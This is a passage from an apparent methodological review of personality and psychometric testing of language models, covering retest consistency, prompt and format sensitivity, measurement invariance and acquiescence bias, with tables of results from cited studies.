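| GPT-4o | 0.86 (0.74 to 0.94) | 0.55 (0.30 to 0.60) | 0.69 (0.50 to 0.74) |
| Gemini | 0.37 (0.16 to 0.76) | 0.08 (−0.12 to 0.19) | 0.66 (0.24 to 0.89) |
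| Llama 3 | 0.89 (0.53 to 0.97) | 0.70 (0.33 to 0.82) | 0.79 (0.69 to 0.82) |
| Mixtral | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.92) | 0.21 (−0.13 to 0.75) | 0.26 (−0.08 to 0.73) |

Agreement depended on the combination of model and questionnaire. GPT-4's agreement was worse than chance on most of the BFI-2 but good on two of the three Dark Triad scales. Most models repeated their BFI-2 answers more consistently than their HEXACO-100 answers. Bodroža and colleagues suggest that the BFI-2's opening phrase, "I am someone who...", makes consistent answers easier, whereas many HEXACO-100 items describe specific experiences, such as cleaning an office, that a model has to improvise.

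These coefficients are not comparable with the BFI-2 retest figures for people, which measure whether people keep their rank among other people. The coefficients for models measure whether one model's answers to different items keep the same rank order. When all the answers to a scale are nearly the same, kappa can be zero even though almost nothing changed. GPT-4o's altruism score was 5.00 on one occasion and 4.75 on the other, so one of four answers differed by one point, yet kappa was 0.00.

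A scale score can also stay the same when the answers behind it change. GPT-4's conscientiousness score on the BFI-2 was 3.67 both times, although kappa for the 12 items was −0.20. The model had changed many of its answers, but the changes cancelled out. The scale score alone would suggest perfect stability, so a retest should also report agreement on the items.

### Temperature, updates and conversation history

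At temperature 0, a repeat test mainly checks whether the software is deterministic. In Sandhan and colleagues' data, its result is a poor guide to results on other versions of the test. The table gives the percentage of the 120 items that received the same score in all three runs, with each item asked in a separate conversation. The first column repeats an identical prompt at temperature 0. The second compares runs at temperatures of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and the others compare three versions of the prompt at temperature 0.

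| Model | Identical prompt | Temperature | Option wording | Option order | Instructions | Item wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 87 | 41 | 12 | 12 | 26 | 72 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84 | 71 | 69 | 45 | 53 | 54 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 100 | 90 | 59 | 37 | 46 | 58 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100 | 72 | 25 | 24 | 26 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 40 | 39 | 8 | 39 | 55 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99 | 88 | 49 | 33 | 13 | 47 |
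| Llama-3.1-405B | 93 | 46 | 62 | 54 | 43 | 54 |

Three models gave identical answers each time they took the same questionnaire. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave consistent answers to only 8% of the items when the order of the options changed. Three random picks from five options would all agree 4% of the time. Exact agreement is a strict measure because even a shift from "very accurate" to "moderately accurate" counts as a failure, and such small shifts can average out over a scale. Still, the model's perfect retest result did not predict how much its answers would change with the layout.

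To measure the variation users encounter, a researcher has to run the questionnaire many times in fresh conversations, at the temperature people normally use, and report the spread. The temperature column shows that this spread differs widely between models. Gemini-1.5-Flash kept 90% of its answers across the three settings, while GPT-3.5-Turbo kept only 41%.

Whether scores stay stable when a model is updated has to be tested separately. Huang and colleagues gave the BFI to GPT-3.5-Turbo every two weeks from September 2023 to January 2024, a period that included a change of version. For each trait, they tested whether the highest and lowest scores differed from the average. Nine of the ten differences were not significant. The exception was the highest agreeableness score, which was 4.37 against an average of 4.20. This is good evidence that one update left one model's scores roughly unchanged.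 It does not cover other updates, so a published score should name the exact version.

Conversation history can change the answers even when the version and the temperature stay fixed. In Sandhan and colleagues' study, keeping earlier questions and answers in the conversation generally made the models more consistent, but it also shifted their trait scores, most of all for GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo. To see where the consistency came from, the researchers changed the answer to every earlier question to the middle option, "neither accurate nor inaccurate", which the models rarely chose. Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B then chose it every time, and the two GPT models chose it far more often than before, but not always.

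Sandhan and colleagues read the GPT models' partial resistance as a sign of intrinsic personality, but it shows only that these models did not simply copy their previous answers. Greater consistency also improved accuracy only slightly. When GPT-3.5-Turbo played 32 fictional characters, keeping the history raised the share of identical answers across three runs from 35% to 51%. The average error against human ratings of the characters fell from 6.94 to 6.45, compared with 8.21 for random answers.

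Recent studies of simulated people also find that scores can be stable between conversations without being stable within one. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models played patients and filled in a symptom questionnaire in 50 separate runs. For five of the six models, the standard deviation between runs averaged only 2 to 4% of the mean score. But when the researchers added nine exchanges of neutral conversation, the scores of four out of five models drifted upwards. The simulated patients' scores were also higher than those published for real patients, so they were inaccurate despite being highly repeatable.

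A model's persona can also fade without much change in its answers to a repeated questionnaire. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the characters' self-descriptions hardly changed between the 6th and 18th turns of a conversation, by at most 0.20 points on average. Over the same conversations, observers' ratings of the characters with the most pronounced traits fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on the persona prompt's format.

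The topic of the preceding conversation also affects the answers. In *Stick to your Role!* (2024), simulated people discussed different subjects and then completed a values questionnaire. The paper measured stability by whether the characters kept their rank order on each value from one topic to the next. Mixtral, Mistral, Qwen and GPT-3.5 models were more stable than Llama 2 and Phi models, but all of them were less stable than humans, even though the comparison favoured the models.

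### Changes that human scores survive

Studies that Gupta and colleagues cite found that people's personality scores stay the same when the answer options are reversed. Models' answers, by contrast, have varied with option order since the first tests. *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023) reported that they lacked "option-order symmetry". In Sandhan and colleagues' study, even the best model kept only 54% of its answers across three orders when each item appeared alone.

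Question order matters less, at least for some models. Sandhan and colleagues cite research that found people's scores are robust to it. The profiles of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo were too, but those of Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B changed considerably, especially when all the questions about one trait were grouped together. Huang and colleagues also found no significant effect of order for GPT-3.5-Turbo when they checked 100 of their configurations.

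Rewording is harder to judge because a new wording may change an item's meaning. The fairest design gives the same rewordings to people and models. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) did this with three wordings of the BFI-2 items. It concluded that models' scores are highly volatile on repeated measurement, change with the phrasing of the input, and lack the stability of people's scores. The study proposes treating a model's personality as a distribution of scores that varies with the situation.

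*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found the opposite pattern in moral judgements. People and models rated the morality of scenarios in an original and a reworded form. Ratings of the two forms correlated at only 0.54 for people, but at 0.99 for GPT-4o mini. If a rewording changes what happens in a scenario, the rating should change too, and the model's stability is a fault. A parallel-forms test therefore needs evidence that the two forms mean the same thing.

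Researchers usually check that paraphrases keep the original meaning by reading them, as Huang and colleagues and Sandhan and colleagues did. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) adds an automatic check, in which a semantic similarity measure must match each paraphrase to its original. It defines paraphrase sensitivity as the share of answers that differ between the two forms. Neither check shows that people would answer both forms alike. Establishing that requires a human sample, and measurement invariance is an even stricter standard.

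### Ranking statements instead of rating them

A larger change of format is to drop the rating scale. In a forced-choice test, the respondent ranks several statements by how well they fit. If the statements are about equally flattering, the respondent cannot look good by agreeing with all of them. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, built such a test from 120 IPIP items, in blocks of three statements about different traits. They matched the statements using desirability ratings from the six models they then tested.

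Each model ranked every block in all six possible orders, at temperature 0. The researchers also gave the items individually on a seven-point rating scale and computed a consistency index for each format. GPT-4o scored 0.92 on the forced-choice test and 0.73 on the rating scale. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.93 and 0.70, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.82 and 0.33. Only GLM-4-9B was more consistent on the rating scale, where it scored 0.85, compared with 0.78 on the forced-choice test.

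The two indices share a name but measure different things. The forced-choice index shows how often a model ranks two statements the same way when their position changes. It cannot fall below 0.50, and random rankings would produce about 0.66. The rating-scale index compares a model's average on forward-keyed items with its average on recoded reverse-keyed items to detect a tendency to agree regardless of content. The higher forced-choice figures therefore do not prove that the format is more reliable, but they show that GPT-4o ranked a typical pair of statements the same way in five to six of the six orders. This suggests that position has little influence on its rankings in this task.

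Changing the format also changed the profiles. On the rating scale, the models' scores for conscientiousness and agreeableness were nearly identical. On the forced-choice test, conscientiousness scored clearly higher for most models, and extraversion was much lower than before. Li and colleagues cite human studies in which both formats give similar overall results. They attribute the drop in extraversion to the removal of socially desirable answers, but the scoring may also contribute. A forward-keyed statement adds one point to its trait's score if the model ranks it first and subtracts one if the model ranks it last. In a block of three such statements the points always add up to zero, so one trait's score can rise only if another's falls.

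Such scores describe which traits are strongest within one respondent. They are poorly suited to showing that one model has more of a trait than another, since a model with high levels of everything would look average. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) notes that forced choice reduces faking in people, but that this advantage depends on scoring with statistical models based on item response theory, which estimate the level of each trait from the whole pattern of choices. Li and colleagues added up points instead, so their test lacks the scoring that this advantage depends on.

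## Testing whether a questionnaire measures the same thing in humans and models

Rewording or reformatting a questionnaire shows how much a model's score changes, but not whether the score is comparable with a person's. The claim that GPT-4 is more extraverted than the average person also requires measurement invariance, which psychologists routinely test for when they translate a questionnaire or use it in a new country. Two research groups tried to compare models with people in this way, but neither could run the formal test because the models' answers lacked the structure it assumes.

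### The factor model

Psychologists define measurement invariance with a factor model, an equation that links a respondent's trait level to the answer on each item:

item response = intercept + loading × trait + error

In symbols, the answer to item i is Xᵢ = τᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ. The trait level ξ cannot be observed. The loading λᵢ is how much the answer rises when the trait rises by one point, so a strong item has a high loading, and a reverse-keyed item has a negative loading until the researcher recodes it. The intercept τᵢ is the expected answer at a trait level of zero. In practice, it reflects how readily respondents agree with the item, whatever their trait level. The error εᵢ covers everything else that affects the answer.

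Invariance means that people or models with the same trait level have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025), a position paper, writes this as F(X|ξ, g) = F(X|ξ), where F is the distribution of answers X, ξ is the trait level and g is the group. A person and a model with the same level of extraversion should therefore have the same chance of giving each answer to each item.

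Suppose humans and models both have an average trait level of 3. An item has a loading of 0.8 in both groups, but its intercept is 1.0 for humans and 1.6 for models. The item then averages 1.0 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4 for humans and 1.6 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.0 for models. A researcher who applies the human equation to the models' average of 4.0 would infer a trait level of (4.0 − 1.0) / 0.8 = 3.75 and report a trait difference that does not exist.

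Unequal loadings cause a different problem. The error varies with the trait level, so no fixed correction can remove it. If the item has an intercept of 2.2 and a loading of 0.4 for models, both groups average 3.4 at trait level 3, and the item seems to work equally well for both. At trait level 4, however, humans average 4.2 and models 3.8. The human equation would convert the models' average to a trait level of 3.5 instead of 4.

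### What each level of invariance permits

Researchers test invariance one level at a time, and each level requires the groups to share one more part of the equation. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021), a study of how people rate hate speech, calls the last three levels weak, strong and strict invariance. Weak invariance is also known as metric invariance, and strong invariance as scalar invariance.

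| Level | What the groups must share | What researchers may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items go with which trait | The general structure of the answers |
| Metric (weak) | Also the loadings | How the trait relates to other variables |
| Scalar (strong) | Also the intercepts | Average trait levels |
| Strict | Also the error variances | The spread of observed scores, as well as their averages |

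Scalar invariance is needed to claim that models are more agreeable than people, because that claim compares averages. Metric invariance is enough to claim that agreeableness is related to cooperation equally strongly in both groups, as *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025) explains in its notes on the method.

The usual test is multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. In confirmatory factor analysis (CFA), the researcher specifies in advance which items load on which trait and sets all other loadings to zero. Software then finds the loadings that best reproduce the observed relations between items, and fit indices measure how closely they do so. The Comparative Fit Index (CFI) compares the factor model with one in which the items are unrelated, and 1 is the best value. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the remaining misfit, which is ideally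 0. Researchers commonly require a CFI of at least 0.95 and an RMSEA of at most 0.06.

With several groups, the researcher first fits the same structure to each, then forces the loadings to be equal across groups, then the intercepts. If the fit hardly changes at a step, that level of invariance holds. *Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers* (2017) gives the usual limits for samples above 300: a fall of 0.010 in CFI, supplemented by a rise of 0.015 in RMSEA, counts against invariance. Across countries, its own questionnaire reached only partial scalar invariance, which permits comparisons of trait averages as long as at least two items per trait have equal intercepts.

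Questionnaires given to people can pass invariance tests comfortably. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) tested a new scale across gender, first-generation student status and field of study, and the comparative fit index (CFI) never changed by more than 0.002. This result justified comparing average scores between groups, such as male and female students.

### Agreement with opposite statements

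Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, put these questions to the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and to the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. The study appeared in 2025 in the proceedings of an ACM conference on equity and access in algorithms.

In the first experiment, each model answered the 50-item IPIP questionnaire without a persona, and its answers were compared with those of 1,015,342 people who had taken the same test online. Each respondent's "agree bias" was their average on the forward-keyed items minus their average on the reverse-keyed items after recoding. A respondent who answers according to the trait should score about 0, because both kinds of item point to the same trait level. One who answers 5 to everything would score 4.

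The average human bias was close to 0. GPT-4's bias was 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had biases of up to 1.5. A bias of 1.5 means that the model's raw answers to the two kinds of item, weighted equally, average 3.75 instead of 3. For GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, Sühr and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that the bias came from the human distribution (p < 0.005). GPT-4's bias was larger than that of 89% of people, but the difference was not statistically significant.

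In the factor model, a tendency to agree raises the intercepts of all items before recoding. The result is therefore direct evidence against scalar invariance for two of the three models. It is weaker evidence about the loadings, because one questionnaire per model provides no variation to estimate them from.

### The missing five-factor pattern

The second experiment created that variation. The models answered the 60-item BFI-2 in three settings, with 100 completed questionnaires in each:

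- with a persona, and each item in a separate conversation
- with a persona, and all items in one conversation, so that earlier answers stayed visible
- without a persona, in one conversation, after the researchers had filled in the first answer with one of the five options.

The 100 personas came from the same collection of short descriptions that Serapio-García and colleagues used. One describes a vegan who practises yoga daily and works in marketing. Sühr and colleagues also tried the test with neither a persona nor a prepared first answer. At temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, on most items the two GPT models gave the same answer every time, which made factor analysis impossible.

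The researchers first ran a principal component analysis with five components. This method looks for a few combinations of items that account for most of the differences between completed questionnaires. In human data, each component has strong loadings for the 12 items of one Big Five trait and weak loadings for the rest. The trait's reverse-keyed items load in the opposite direction to its forward-keyed items.

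None of the models showed this pattern in any setting. With personas, GPT-4's loadings partly separated forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items, but GPT-3.5's and Llama 2's did not when each item had its own conversation. Without personas, Llama 2's answers formed only two components. The setting without personas provides the weakest evidence of the three, because its 100 questionnaires had only five different starting points and the GPT models ran at temperature 0, where the same starting point should lead to nearly the same answers.

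Sühr and colleagues then fitted four confirmatory models. The first had a single factor for each trait. The second divided each trait into three subscales, such as sociability, assertiveness and energy level for extraversion. The third kept these subscales and added a factor for the tendency to agree, and the fourth included all five traits together. The third model fits human answers acceptably or nearly so, but fitting it produced no solution for any of the language models, so it is not in the table. The table's results are averages over traits, except in the last column. Omega-h is the version of McDonald's omega that counts only the general factor.

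| Respondents | Alpha | Omega-h | One factor: CFI / RMSEA | Three subscales: CFI / RMSEA | Five traits: CFI / RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, personas, one conversation | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.49 / 0.65 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.32 / 0.39 |
| Llama 2, personas, separate items | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.47 / 0.33 | 0.46 / 0.33 | 0.29 / 0.20 |
| Llama 2, prepared first answer | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.39 / 0.15 | no solution | no solution |
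| GPT-3.5, personas, one conversation | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 / 0.10 | 0.39 / 0.15 | 0.36 / 0.10 |
| GPT-3.5, personas, separate items | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.51 / 0.17 | 0.39 / 0.18 | 0.24 / 0.13 |
| GPT-3.5, prepared first answer | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.74 / 0.10 | no solution | 0.35 / 0.10 |
| GPT-4, personas, one conversation | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.78 / 0.13 | 0.55 / 0.25 | 0.58 / 0.12 |
| GPT-4, personas, separate items | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 / 0.18 | 0.50 / 0.25 | 0.53 / 0.12 |
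| GPT-4, prepared first answer | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.63 / 0.08 | no solution | 0.33 / 0.10 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.79 / 0.13 | 0.90 / 0.09 | 0.71 / 0.07 |

With personas, every model reached the customary 0.70 on both reliability coefficients, but the factor model did not come near an acceptable fit for any of them. Llama 2 had the highest alpha and the worst fit. Sühr and colleagues conclude that neither coefficient can be interpreted as reliability when the factor model fails. Sijtsma and Pfadt are less strict and hold that alpha remains a lower bound to reliability however many traits the items measure. On either view, Llama 2's alpha of 0.94 is not evidence that the extraversion items measure extraversion in that model.

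They also note that their coefficients are lower than those Serapio-García and colleagues found for PaLM models. The longer IPIP-NEO may be more reliable, or PaLM may have been better at simulating a range of personalities.

### How far the failure reaches

Sühr and colleagues conclude that the BFI-2 is not measurement invariant between humans and these models. The different loading patterns support this conclusion and are enough to rule out comparing scores directly. If agreeing with "outgoing, sociable" correlates with agreeing with other extraversion items in people, but with a mix of unrelated items in GPT-3.5's answers, the two extraversion scores do not measure the same thing, and the difference between them has no clear meaning.

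The fit indices are weaker support than the loadings, because the human data miss the cut-offs too. With one factor per trait and all items in one conversation, GPT-4's CFI is 0.78, close to the human value of 0.79. The human row also combines several data sets, and its five-trait figures come from the IPIP questionnaire instead of the BFI-2. The five-trait model estimates about 130 quantities from 100 questionnaires, and such small samples tend to make large factor models appear to fit worse than they do.

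Dividing each trait into three subscales improves CFI from 0.79 to 0.90 for people but lowers it from 0.78 to 0.55 for GPT-4. This comparison has a more specific flaw, because the analysis of the language models fixed the correlations between subscales at zero. If the subscales could correlate freely, the one-factor model would be a special case of the three-subscale model, so adding subscales could hardly make the fit worse. The drop for GPT-4 must therefore come from fixing the correlations at zero. It shows that GPT-4's answers to the sociability, assertiveness and energy items are correlated, as people's are.

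Sühr and colleagues did not run the decisive multi-group test. They argue that it requires an acceptable fit within each group, since forcing the parameters to be equal can only make the fit worse. Not all researchers follow this rule. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) describes a dispute over it, in which some methodologists call the requirement unrealistic for surveys of many countries. The study of the student questionnaire on reliance on AI went ahead with the multi-group test at a CFI of about 0.90. For GPT-4, whose one-factor fit resembled the human one, the test could have shown which items had different loadings and by how much.

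As in Serapio-García and colleagues' study, the respondents in the second experiment were mostly characters. A description of someone's diet and job may contain few clues to conscientiousness, for example, and a structure can't emerge for a trait on which the characters barely differ. So the study undermines claims that a simulated population has human-like personality scores, at least for these three models from 2023. Comparing GPT-4's own score with a human average still requires evidence that the items work the same way for the model and for humans, and no such evidence exists for these models.

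### A second test, without personas

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) ran a similar comparison with different questionnaires and a different source of variation in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, published in 2025 in *Computers in Human Behavior: Artificial Humans*. They gave the 60-item HEXACO questionnaire and the 42-item Dark Side of Humanity Scale, which measures traits such as psychopathy and sadistic cruelty, to 365 people from a representative British sample. They then collected 401 sets of answers from each of three models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. They varied the models' answers by drawing a random temperature between 0 and 1 for each run, and the prompt contained no persona.

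Most of the planned analyses failed. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to several items in every run, so the researchers had to exclude it. On the dark-trait scale, the items shared too little variance in the other two models' answers to justify looking for factors. On the HEXACO, the CFA for GPT-3.5 Turbo produced trait correlations larger than 1, which is impossible, and the CFA for GPT-4 found no solution. The human sample's fit was mediocre, with a CFI of 0.75.

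Peereboom and colleagues therefore looked for whatever factors the HEXACO answers contained. The human answers largely matched the theory, apart from an extra seventh factor and a few misplaced items. In both GPT models, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items from different traits. Only a few small factors in GPT-4's answers grouped items that belong together. To check whether varying the temperature had caused this, they collected another 401 sets of answers at each of ten fixed temperatures, and again found no sensible structure.

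In the same study, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored significantly higher than people on sadistic cruelty and entitlement rage, which might look like a safety problem if one compared only average scores. But its scores on all four dark traits rose with its honesty-humility score, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.41. In people, these correlations ran from −0.33 to −0.57, as one would expect of opposite traits. For GPT-4 they were also negative, from −0.22 to −0.24. Peereboom and colleagues warn that researchers who looked only at such correlations could have concluded that the questionnaires were valid for GPT-4.

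The paper concludes that human questionnaires do not measure similar traits in these models, and that the traits may not exist there. The study's design cannot support the second claim, because repeated runs of one model with one prompt differ mainly by chance. Factor analysis of chance variation should produce arbitrary factors even if the model had a stable personality.

Peereboom and colleagues recognise that no questionnaire can be validated on a single individual, but argue that if a model were an individual, the correlations between dark traits and honesty-humility should still have the usual direction. That doesn't follow, because those correlations describe differences between people, and random fluctuations within one respondent need not show the same pattern. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), which tested 17 models on sexism, racism and morality, avoids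 factor analysis on the grounds that models do not meet its assumptions. In *Personality Without Persons?* (2026), Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues used a more direct design, treating each of 244 models as one respondent.

### Newer simulated populations

In later studies, simulated people have sometimes reproduced the factor structure of a human questionnaire. Wang (2025), in *Exploring the Psychometric Validity of AI-Generated Student Responses*, had GPT-4o play 2,000 students who completed the Academic Motivation Scale. Exploratory and confirmatory factor analysis recovered the scale's published structure. This is evidence of configural invariance at most, because two groups can share a factor structure but differ in loadings and intercepts.

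*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) went further and ran the multi-group test, comparing men with women in its simulated population. CFI was 0.954 when the groups shared only the structure and 0.953 when they also shared the loadings, so metric invariance held. Forcing the intercepts to be equal lowered CFI to 0.932, a drop about twice the usual limit. The study reports limited evidence for scalar invariance, so the average scores of simulated men and women can't safely be compared. The study also compared simulated answers with human ones. Their structure and loadings matched throughout, and their intercepts also matched on two newly written scales, but the correlations in the two sets of data differed substantially.

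Those findings are compatible because metric and scalar invariance don't restrict how strongly traits correlate. Other studies suggest that models exaggerate these correlations. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* reports that models reproduce the human pattern of correlations between scales but make them too strong, even after a correction for measurement error. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared personas played by 28 models with respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey, a large American survey. Across 52 attitude questions, the personas' opinions were much more tightly linked than those of real people.

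The results also vary between models and questionnaires. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared the factors in simulated and real Lithuanian employees' answers to a work engagement questionnaire. For 10 of their 37 models, the resemblance was no better than when the items were shuffled. They also tried an invariance check based on the change in CFI, but dropped it because the CFAs did not reliably converge on the shorter subscales at this sample size. These models date from late 2024 to mid-2026, so convergence problems are not confined to the generation that Sühr and colleagues tested.

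### Whether the standard is too strict

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, object that even human groups often fail these tests. They cite research in which a common Big Five questionnaire reached only configural invariance across cultures and the CFI for extraversion and openness was generally below 0.90 across countries. They argue that no simulation can be expected to resemble people more closely than people from different cultures resemble one another. A pass-or-fail test also cannot show whether simulations are improving. They prefer to check whether simulated personality changes with age as human personality does.

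Researchers have a similar dispute about measuring values. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, uses an index of emancipative values created by the political scientist Christian Welzel. Welzel rejects strict invariance requirements. Sokolov found that even among humans, the index is not invariant across countries, except for its questions on reproductive choice.

Bai and colleagues are right that a simulation can fail an invariance test and still be useful. A simulation that gets steadily closer to human data is making progress, and CFA is a poor way to track it. But the fact that questionnaires also fail these tests between groups of people does not make scores comparable. When a questionnaire lacks scalar invariance between two countries, the difference between their average scores is open to the same doubt as the difference between models and people. The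 proposed alternative has the same problem, because matching the age curves of simulated and real people means comparing average scores, which requires equal intercepts. A looser standard, such as partial invariance, is easier to defend than no test at all.

### Formats, prompts and languages as groups

A multi-group test can also compare two versions of a questionnaire, rather than humans and models. A researcher could have 500 personas complete the BFI-2 twice, once with the answer options running from "disagree" to "agree" and once in the opposite order, and treat the two sets of responses as the groups. Because the same personas answer both versions, the analysis should allow each item's errors to be correlated across versions. The same design works for two prompts or two languages.

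Testing invariance across versions of a questionnaire would add to the parallel-forms checks, which compare scores, by showing why the scores differ. If only the intercepts change with the order of the options, the format shifts the level of the answers, and researchers can still compare personas that all receive the same version. If the loadings change, the two versions no longer measure the trait in the same way. If the parameters of only one item change, the cause is probably its wording or translation, which the researcher can fix.

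Most published work on models compares only scores. Ye and colleagues list several studies of consistency across repeated trials, prompts and languages, and these compare the models' outputs. *AIPsychoBench* (2025) gave models the same scales in several languages and measured how much the scores differed from the English ones. The largest difference was in Arabic, where scores on a subscale about how far a person's self-worth depends on God's love rose by an average of 20.2% of the maximum. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found an average difference of 0.26 points per item between Lithuanian and English versions for the same simulated employees.

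*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites deviations of 5 to 20% between translations as a violation of measurement invariance, but a difference in scores can't establish that. For example, the Arabic items may be easier to agree with, which would be a difference in intercepts. Or a prompt in Arabic may lead the model to answer as a more religious person would, in which case the items work properly and the simulated respondent has a different level of the trait. A formal invariance test is needed to separate these explanations. No such test comparing formats, prompts or languages appears to have been published for language models.

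Such a test would also need reverse-keyed items. Suppose that a translation raises the answer to every item by 0.6 points and that every loading is 0.8. A trait average 0.75 points higher would produce the same answers, so the analysis would show equal intercepts and a difference in the trait. Reverse-keyed items would help distinguish the two explanations, because a general readiness to agree raises the raw answers to both kinds of item, whereas a higher trait level raises the answers to forward-keyed items and lowers the answers to reverse-keyed ones.

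## What reverse-keyed items reveal about response bias

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used reverse-keyed items to separate trait from response bias in 56 instruction-tuned models. They conclude that most of the apparent psychological differences between the models come from response bias.

The panel consisted of 46 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and 10 proprietary models, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok that the researchers tested in April and May 2026. Each model counted as one respondent and answered without a persona. The 29 instruments each measure a single trait or one aspect of it. Five are the Big Five scales of the 300-item IPIP-NEO, for which answers from 20,993 people were available. The other 24 measure risk preference. They include 21 questionnaire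 scales and three tasks in which the respondent chooses between options with different risks, and they come with data from 1,507 people.

### Separating the trait from the bias

Meyer and colleagues start from a simple equation for respondent i's answer to item j:

xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a scale from 1 to 5), θ is the trait level, b is the response bias and ε is random error. The key k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. It multiplies only the trait part, so reverse-keying an item flips the effect of the trait on the response but not the effect of the bias.

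The errors roughly cancel out over many items. If F is the average answer to the forward-keyed items and R is the average answer to the reverse-keyed items before recoding, then

F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

Subtracting one equation from the other removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

θ = m + (F − R) / 2

b = (F + R) / 2 − m

Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the forward-keyed agreeableness items and 3.8 on the reverse-keyed ones, on a scale from 1 to 5. It agrees that it sympathises with others, and nearly as strongly that it insults them. Its estimated trait level is 3 + (4.2 − 3.8) / 2 = 3.2, and its bias toward agreeing is (4.2 + 3.8) / 2 − 3 = +1.0. A researcher who used only the forward-keyed items would report an agreeableness score of 4.2, while one who used only the reverse-keyed items would report 6 − 3.8 = 2.2.

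For any mixture of items, the expected score is θ + (1 − 2p)b, where p is the proportion of reverse-keyed items. The ten-item agreeableness scale, with four reverse-keyed items, would give this model a score of 3.4. The bias cancels only when half the items are reverse-keyed, which is called balanced keying. Meyer and colleagues introduce the term "response orthogonality" for the degree to which trait and bias lead to opposite answers on an instrument's items.

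The choice of items can also reverse a ranking. A second model with the same trait level of 3.2 but a bias of −0.5 would score 2.7 on the forward-keyed items and 3.7 on the reverse-keyed ones. It would seem less agreeable than the first model on one half of the scale and more agreeable on the other.

On a scale from 1 to 5, the agree bias that Sühr and colleagues measured equals F − (6 − R) = F + R − 6, which is twice b. Their results therefore correspond to a b of 0.3 points for GPT-4 and up to 0.75 points for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

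### How much of the difference between models is bias

To find out whether respondents differ mainly in the trait or in response bias, Meyer and colleagues correlated F with R across respondents. If people differ mainly in neuroticism, those who agree most with "I worry about things" will agree least with "I keep my cool", and the correlation will be negative. If they differ mainly in how readily they agree, the correlation will be positive.

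The size of the correlation also gives the proportions. Write σ²(θ) and σ²(b) for the variances of the trait and the bias, and assume that the two are independent. Leaving random error aside, F and R each have a variance of σ²(b) + σ²(θ), and their covariance is σ²(b) − σ²(θ). Their correlation is therefore

ρ = (σ²(b) − σ²(θ)) / (σ²(b) + σ²(θ))

and the share of the variance that comes from bias is

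bias share = σ²(b) / (σ²(b) + σ²(θ)) = (1 + ρ) / 2

A correlation of −1 means that the differences come entirely from the trait, and +1 means that they come entirely from response bias. The table shows the results for the IPIP-NEO, where 40 to 60% of the items on each scale are reverse-keyed.

| Trait | All 56 models | 51 models that varied their answers | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | +0.63 | −0.73 |
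| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | +0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | +0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | +0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | +0.59 | −0.82 |

The bias share is 81 to 90% for the models and 9 to 16% for people. Five models each gave one number for all 300 items, which is the most extreme bias possible. Without those five, the models' share is still roughly 78 to 87%.

With only 56 respondents, the figures for models are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for agreeableness runs from 0.42 to 0.75, or a bias share of 71 to 88%. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats models of different sizes from the same family as independent respondents. But no plausible correction would bring the models close to the human figures.

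### Whether similar characters could explain the result

A bias share can be high because models differ little in the trait, even when the bias itself is small. Suppose that bias has a standard deviation of 0.2 points among both people and models. If people's trait levels have a standard deviation of 0.6, the human bias share is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.36), or 10%. If developers have trained their models to have nearly the same character, so that trait levels have a standard deviation of only 0.1, the models' share is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01), or 80%.

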